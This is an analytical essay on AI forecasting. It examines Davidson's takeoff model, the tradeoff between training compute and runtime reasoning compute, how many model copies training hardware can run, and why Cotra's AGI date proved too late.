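Forecasters who built on Cotra's report have mostly assumed that compute for running models will be plentiful, because the hardware that trains a transformative model could then run an enormous number of copies of it. Long reasoning reduces the number of copies, but it may also mean that a smaller training run is enough. Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's method in 2023, estimated that the smaller run could bring full automation about five years closer. By that estimate, long reasoning explains only part of why Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late.

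### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. It starts from Cotra's training requirements and adds an economic simulation in which AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that AGI, meaning AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional, would take 1e36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms and 1e16 FLOP/s to run. The runtime figure equals Cotra's median for F, and the training figure lies between her medians for the medium-horizon and long-horizon neural networks.

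Davidson counts a task as automated only if AI can do it and there is enough compute to replace everyone who now does it. He found that a shortage of runtime compute rarely held automation back. If a 1e36 FLOP training run takes 1e7 seconds, or about four months, the hardware performs 1e29 FLOP/s and could run 1e13 copies at 1e16 FLOP/s each. That matches his figure of about 10 trillion copies, or more than a thousand for every person alive.

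A comment on the LessWrong page *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates that, with the simulation's default settings, training an AGI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one for a human work year of 250 eight-hour days. Running it for that work year, or 7.2e6 seconds, takes about 7e22 FLOP.

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson argues that AI will cost less than a human worker by the time it can do the work. He notes that an Nvidia A100 chip rented for $1 an hour and performed about 1e14 FLOP/s, so matching the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s would cost about $10 an hour, and prices would keep falling. But his estimate for AGI is ten times the brain's compute, which would cost $100 an hour on the same chips. Thinking 100 times longer would raise that to $10,000. He acknowledges that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive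 to run. The small model in the worked example, at 2.3e11 FLOP/s, would cost about a quarter of a cent an hour.

### Thinking longer in place of training more

Davidson also assumes that developers can use runtime compute to make up for a smaller training run. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best improved a model's performance at mathematics as much as making the model 30 times larger. If a training run were ten times too small for AGI, he suggests, 100 times more thinking might close the gap. With so much spare runtime compute, he thinks developers could reduce the necessary training run by one to three orders of magnitude, and possibly more. Including this in the simulation brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

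In Cotra's formula, a larger F, the compute needed to run the model, increases the compute needed for training. Davidson considers the opposite effect, in which a developer uses more runtime compute to make up for a finished model's lack of capability. Both can be right, since a method that uses more compute per task increases the compute needed for each training attempt and may also allow a developer to stop training sooner.

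Davidson's examples differ in how much extra runtime compute is needed to make up for less training. In the example above, ten times less training requires 100 times more runtime compute. In a footnote, he imagines a training run of 1e34 FLOP, 100 times too small for AGI, on hardware that could run 100 billion copies of a true AGI. He guesses that the weaker model could do the work of as many as 1 billion copies, so 100 times less training requires only 100 times more runtime compute. Published test results for reasoning models suggest a smaller increase than either example implies, about 4.5 times more runtime compute for ten times less training. But those results come from exam questions, and Davidson needs the tradeoff to hold for every kind of cognitive work.

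A draft of Davidson's simulation had the trade between training compute and runtime compute switched off. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer urged him to turn it on because the results were very sensitive to it and developers would almost certainly use it. Davidson had written that experiments supported a trade of a few orders of magnitude, while a theoretical argument seemed to support trading almost without limit. The reviewer saw no conflict, because one way of modelling the trade allowed at most about three orders of magnitude.

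In the published summary, Davidson lists the limit on this trade among the seven parameters that matter most for takeoff speed. He also cites the trade as one reason his median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than the median he gives for Cotra's report. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the simulation's website, gives a median of 2045.

A critic of the simulation pointed out that businesses may only want models that are cheap to run. If so, a developer could demonstrate a capability by letting a model think for a very long time, but few customers would pay for that much computation. This objection is strongest for routine work and weaker for AI research, where a developer might pay more than a person's salary for results that improve the next model.

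Horizon length matters less in Davidson's work than in Cotra's. He uses it to estimate how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first 20%. If the first tasks needed only ten-second experiences and the last needed month-long ones, the difference in training compute would exceed five orders of magnitude. His best guess for the whole gap is four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

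### How many copies can the training hardware run?

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Davidson estimated that if nobody could train AGI by about 2035, there would be enough compute to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing models. He credits Lukas Finnveden for help with a rough calculation of this kind, which starts from the cost of training:

Training FLOP = 3 × h × k × m × p²

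Here p is the number of parameters and k is the FLOP per parameter in one forward pass, so a pass takes k × p FLOP. The model trains on m tokens per parameter, or m × p tokens in total. The factor of 3 covers the extra compute for correcting the parameters. The factor h allows for training experiences longer than one token.

h is a multiplier, whereas Cotra's H is a number of seconds. A value of 1.5 means that long experiences add 50% to the compute for predicting text. A developer would reach that value with one 30,000-token trace for every 60,000 tokens of ordinary text.

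With a training run of 3e25 FLOP, h and k at 1.5 and the Chinchilla value of 20 for m, the formula gives

p = √(3e25 / (3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 20)) ≈ 4.7e11 parameters.

One forward pass takes 1.5 × 4.7e11, or about 7.1e11 FLOP. Hardware that completes the training run in 1e7 seconds performs 3e18 FLOP/s, so it can generate about 4.2 million tokens a second. If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, the hardware can run about 424,000 tasks at once. If each task needs 100 times more tokens but must finish in the same time, each copy must write 1,000 tokens a second, and the hardware can run only about 4,200 tasks at once.

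| Training FLOP | Parameters | Tasks at 10 tokens a second | Tasks if each needs 100 times more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e25 | 4.7e11 | 424,000 | 4,200 |
| 3e27 | 4.7e12 | 4.2 million | 42,000 |
| 3e29 | 4.7e13 | 42 million | 424,000 |
| 3e33 | 4.7e15 | 4.2 billion | 42 million |

The number of copies grows only with the square root of the training compute, because a larger run also produces a larger model. A hundredfold increase in tokens per task therefore cancels the extra copies from a ten-thousandfold increase in training compute. These copy counts are upper limits, because a chip that generates text spends much of its time reading memory.

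The same method gives about 77 billion copies for a run of 1e36 FLOP, roughly 130 times fewer than Davidson's 10 trillion. At that scale the Chinchilla recipe gives a model with 9e16 parameters, which would use about 1.3e18 FLOP/s at 10 tokens a second. Davidson instead keeps runtime compute at 1e16 FLOP/s. His figures fit a smaller model that needs a great deal of experience, as in Cotra's longer-horizon anchors.

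The reason is easy to see in Cotra's formula. Training compute is F times the subjective seconds of experience, and running one copy takes F. Dividing one by the other removes F:

Copies = (H × number of data points) / training time in seconds

With the genome anchor's original inputs, a horizon H of 1.7e8 seconds and 7.5e8 data points, the hardware needed to train the model in four months could run about 13 billion copies of it. If H falls to the 12 minutes of an AIME problem, the hardware could run only 54,000 copies. A shorter horizon reduces the compute needed for training, but it also leaves the developer with much less hardware to run the model on.

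The formula also shows that the effect of long reasoning on the number of copies depends on how the model was trained. If a developer trains the model on complete attempts at tasks, and each attempt takes 100 times more tokens than before, training takes 100 times more compute. The developer then needs 100 times more hardware, so the number of copies stays the same. If the model learned mostly by predicting existing text, the longer attempts add little to training compute, and the number of copies falls by a factor of 100. Small reasoning models are much closer to the second case, since only a tiny part of their training compute goes into their own attempts.

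Small models still start with far more copies per unit of training compute because their developers train them on so much text. Pretraining VibeThinker-1.5B took about 1.7e23 FLOP. Hardware that finished that run in four months would perform 1.7e16 FLOP/s, enough to run 74,000 AIME attempts at once at the contestants' pace, each with a 30,000-token trace. A Chinchilla-sized model trained with the same compute would have about 38 billion parameters, and the same hardware could run only about 5,000 copies of it at that speed, even without counting attention.

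Davidson warns that if AGI takes less than 1e28 FLOP to train, developers may not be able to run enough copies to speed up research much. At his runtime of 1e16 FLOP/s, that much compute spread over four months would support 100,000 copies. If each copy had to think 100 times longer, the total would fall to 1,000, fewer than the tens of thousands of people he thought were working on software for leading AI systems. A low training requirement therefore doesn't guarantee a rapid takeoff if the model needs a lot of compute to run.

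### How should developers divide compute between training and use?

A developer with enough hardware to run 10 trillion copies of a model, but work for only a few billion, has probably put too much compute into training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* offers a rule for finding a better balance. Shortly before it appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so training and inference were using about the same amount of compute.

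Epoch AI argues that developers should be expected to use similar amounts of compute for training and inference if they can trade one for the other. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training compute allows the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute, the developer can use 10 units for each, and the total falls from 101 to 20.

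The rule also covers unequal exchange rates. Suppose that β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute. If T is the training compute and I is the inference compute, moving a distance t along the trade changes the total to

T × 10^(−βt) + I × 10^(αt)

Where the total is lowest, a small move in either direction barely changes it, so its derivative at t = 0 is zero. This gives α × I = β × T, which means the developer should spend a share α / (α + β) on training and β / (α + β) on inference.

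For example, if α is 2 and β is 1, a tenfold increase in training cuts inference a hundredfold. A developer who uses 150 units for each can reduce the total from 300 to about 283 by training slightly more. At 200 units for training and 100 for inference, trading in either direction raises the total.

The measured exchange rates in earlier sections give the following shares, with β set to 1.

| Runtime compute that replaces a tenfold saving in training | α | Best share for training | Best share for inference |
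|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times more (models differ only in size) | 0.16 | 14% | 86% |
| 4.5 times more (Chinchilla recipe) | 0.66 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 times more | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 times more (Davidson's example) | 2 | 67% | 33% |

Epoch AI concludes that neither use should exceed the other by a factor of ten or more unless α is below 0.1 or above 10. The table supports this, although the first row comes close to being an exception.

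The rule gives a rough check on Davidson's estimate of how much training compute developers could save. Running 8 billion copies of his AGI for a year would take 2.5e33 FLOP, about 400 times less than training it. If the trade is one for one, the cheapest plan uses about 5e34 FLOP each for training and running the model, which makes the training run 20 times smaller and cuts total compute by a factor of ten. The training run could be about 47 times smaller at the rate of 4.5, and about 6 times smaller at Davidson's rate of 100. These savings fall in or slightly below the lower half of his range of one to three orders of magnitude. They would be smaller if people wanted many more copies.

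This calculation assumes that the exchange rate stays constant over the whole range. Epoch AI's proof requires it to be constant only near the developer's current position, and the group says its conclusion is most likely to fail if developers exhaust the known trades. A developer who has already used every method of saving inference compute might still use nearly all its compute for inference. Epoch AI also leaves out memory limits on inference and the falling price of compute, and it assumes that developers know their future demand.

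The rule gives little guidance on what happens when extra tokens stop improving a model. If a small model can't solve a problem however many tokens it uses, more inference can't replace training, and the developer has to train more. Many of the hardest tasks may be like this when models first attempt them, which would push developers to train more than the table suggests.

### Why was Cotra's date late?

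In February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked why Cotra's report had put AGI in the 2050s despite mostly sound premises, when current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had shortened her timeline to 2040 by 2022, and Alexander thinks it has probably shortened further since.

His main explanation is algorithmic progress. In 2025, John Crox compared the assumptions in Davidson's simulation with newer data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but in the newer data it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years to cross at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's simulation,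 it gave a date of 2030.

Cotra relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 researchers needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because nobody could test improvements on one directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Her caution caused only part of the error, since even halving every 16 months is an improvement of only about 70% a year, compared with 200% in Epoch AI's data.

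Alexander thinks the horizon anchors had little effect on the forecast date because the high and low ones cancelled out. He says that keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. If he is right, correcting the genome anchor would hardly have changed the forecast.

He also argues that METR's measurements rule out the short-horizon anchor, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. But METR's time horizon is not Cotra's H, and a model trained on short experiences might still do long tasks well. Also, the short-horizon anchor's median is 1e31 FLOP, far more than any developer has used, so the limits of current models don't refute it.

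Alexander doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, because most projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do. He suggests that even at AI laboratories, the average employee may stay for less than a year. This matters for the genome anchor, whose horizon runs from 1 to 32 years. But new employees arrive with decades of learning, and the genome anchor is about how to produce something that can learn like that. An employee's short stay in a job doesn't show that their learning took little time.

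### Did anyone count long reasoning?

Alexander considers the arrival of long reasoning in 2024 one of only two sharp bends in the history of AI trends. He thinks it had little to do with why Cotra's forecast predicted too late a date, because she wasn't measuring that variable and the effect was probably too small to show on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

A critic replied that long reasoning explains much of the recent acceleration. The critic argued that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last. On this view, long reasoning changed how capability grows with compute, the one regularity Cotra had relied on. Another reader partly defended Cotra, estimating that long reasoning had given developers about two years of progress almost free. This reader expected the gain to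 stay limited because running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

If long reasoning saves one to three orders of magnitude of training compute, as in Davidson's range, the saving equals roughly one to three years of progress at the measured 10.7-fold a year, or two to five years at the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson expected. That is a small part of a twenty-year error, so Alexander is probably right about the main cause, but it is too large to leave out of a forecast whose median is only a few years away.

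Whether long reasoning counts as algorithmic progress depends on how researchers measure progress. If they measure the training compute a model needs to predict text with a given accuracy, the gain from long reasoning goes uncounted, because reasoning length doesn't affect that number. If they measure the training compute a model needs to reach a given exam score, with no limit on output length, the entire gain looks like better algorithms, even though some of it comes from extra runtime compute. A forecaster who used the second measure and also allowed developers to substitute runtime compute for training compute would count the same gain twice.

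The reviewer of Davidson's draft anticipated part of this problem in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, calling chain of thought a "qualitative advance" that measures like Hernandez and Brown's can't capture. The reviewer thought some new trick of this kind might bring AGI within a few years. A slide presentation of the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, lists as a limitation the assumption that capability equals training compute times the quality of algorithms, which leaves out runtime compute.

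Gundlach and colleagues found that models improved half as fast on GPQA Diamond when cost was held constant, which helps separate better algorithms from extra runtime compute. The result suggests that roughly half of the improvement came from spending more at runtime, on larger models as well as longer reasoning, and the other half from getting more out of the same money. Cheaper chips account for some of that second half, so it doesn't all reflect better algorithms, and the split may be quite different on other benchmarks.

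In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph raises a more basic problem with the runtime estimate. He points out that most of the comparisons behind Cotra's allowance for inefficient human designs, such as that of dialysis machines with kidneys, have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so someone making them twenty years earlier or later would have reached nearly the same figure.

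If he is right, F isn't an estimate for 2020 algorithms, and 2020 is an arbitrary date from which to start adding algorithmic progress. Shifting the starting date by twenty years changes the requirement by a factor of about 190 at the 30% a year that Cotra assumed, and by a factor of about 3.5 billion at 200% a year. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.
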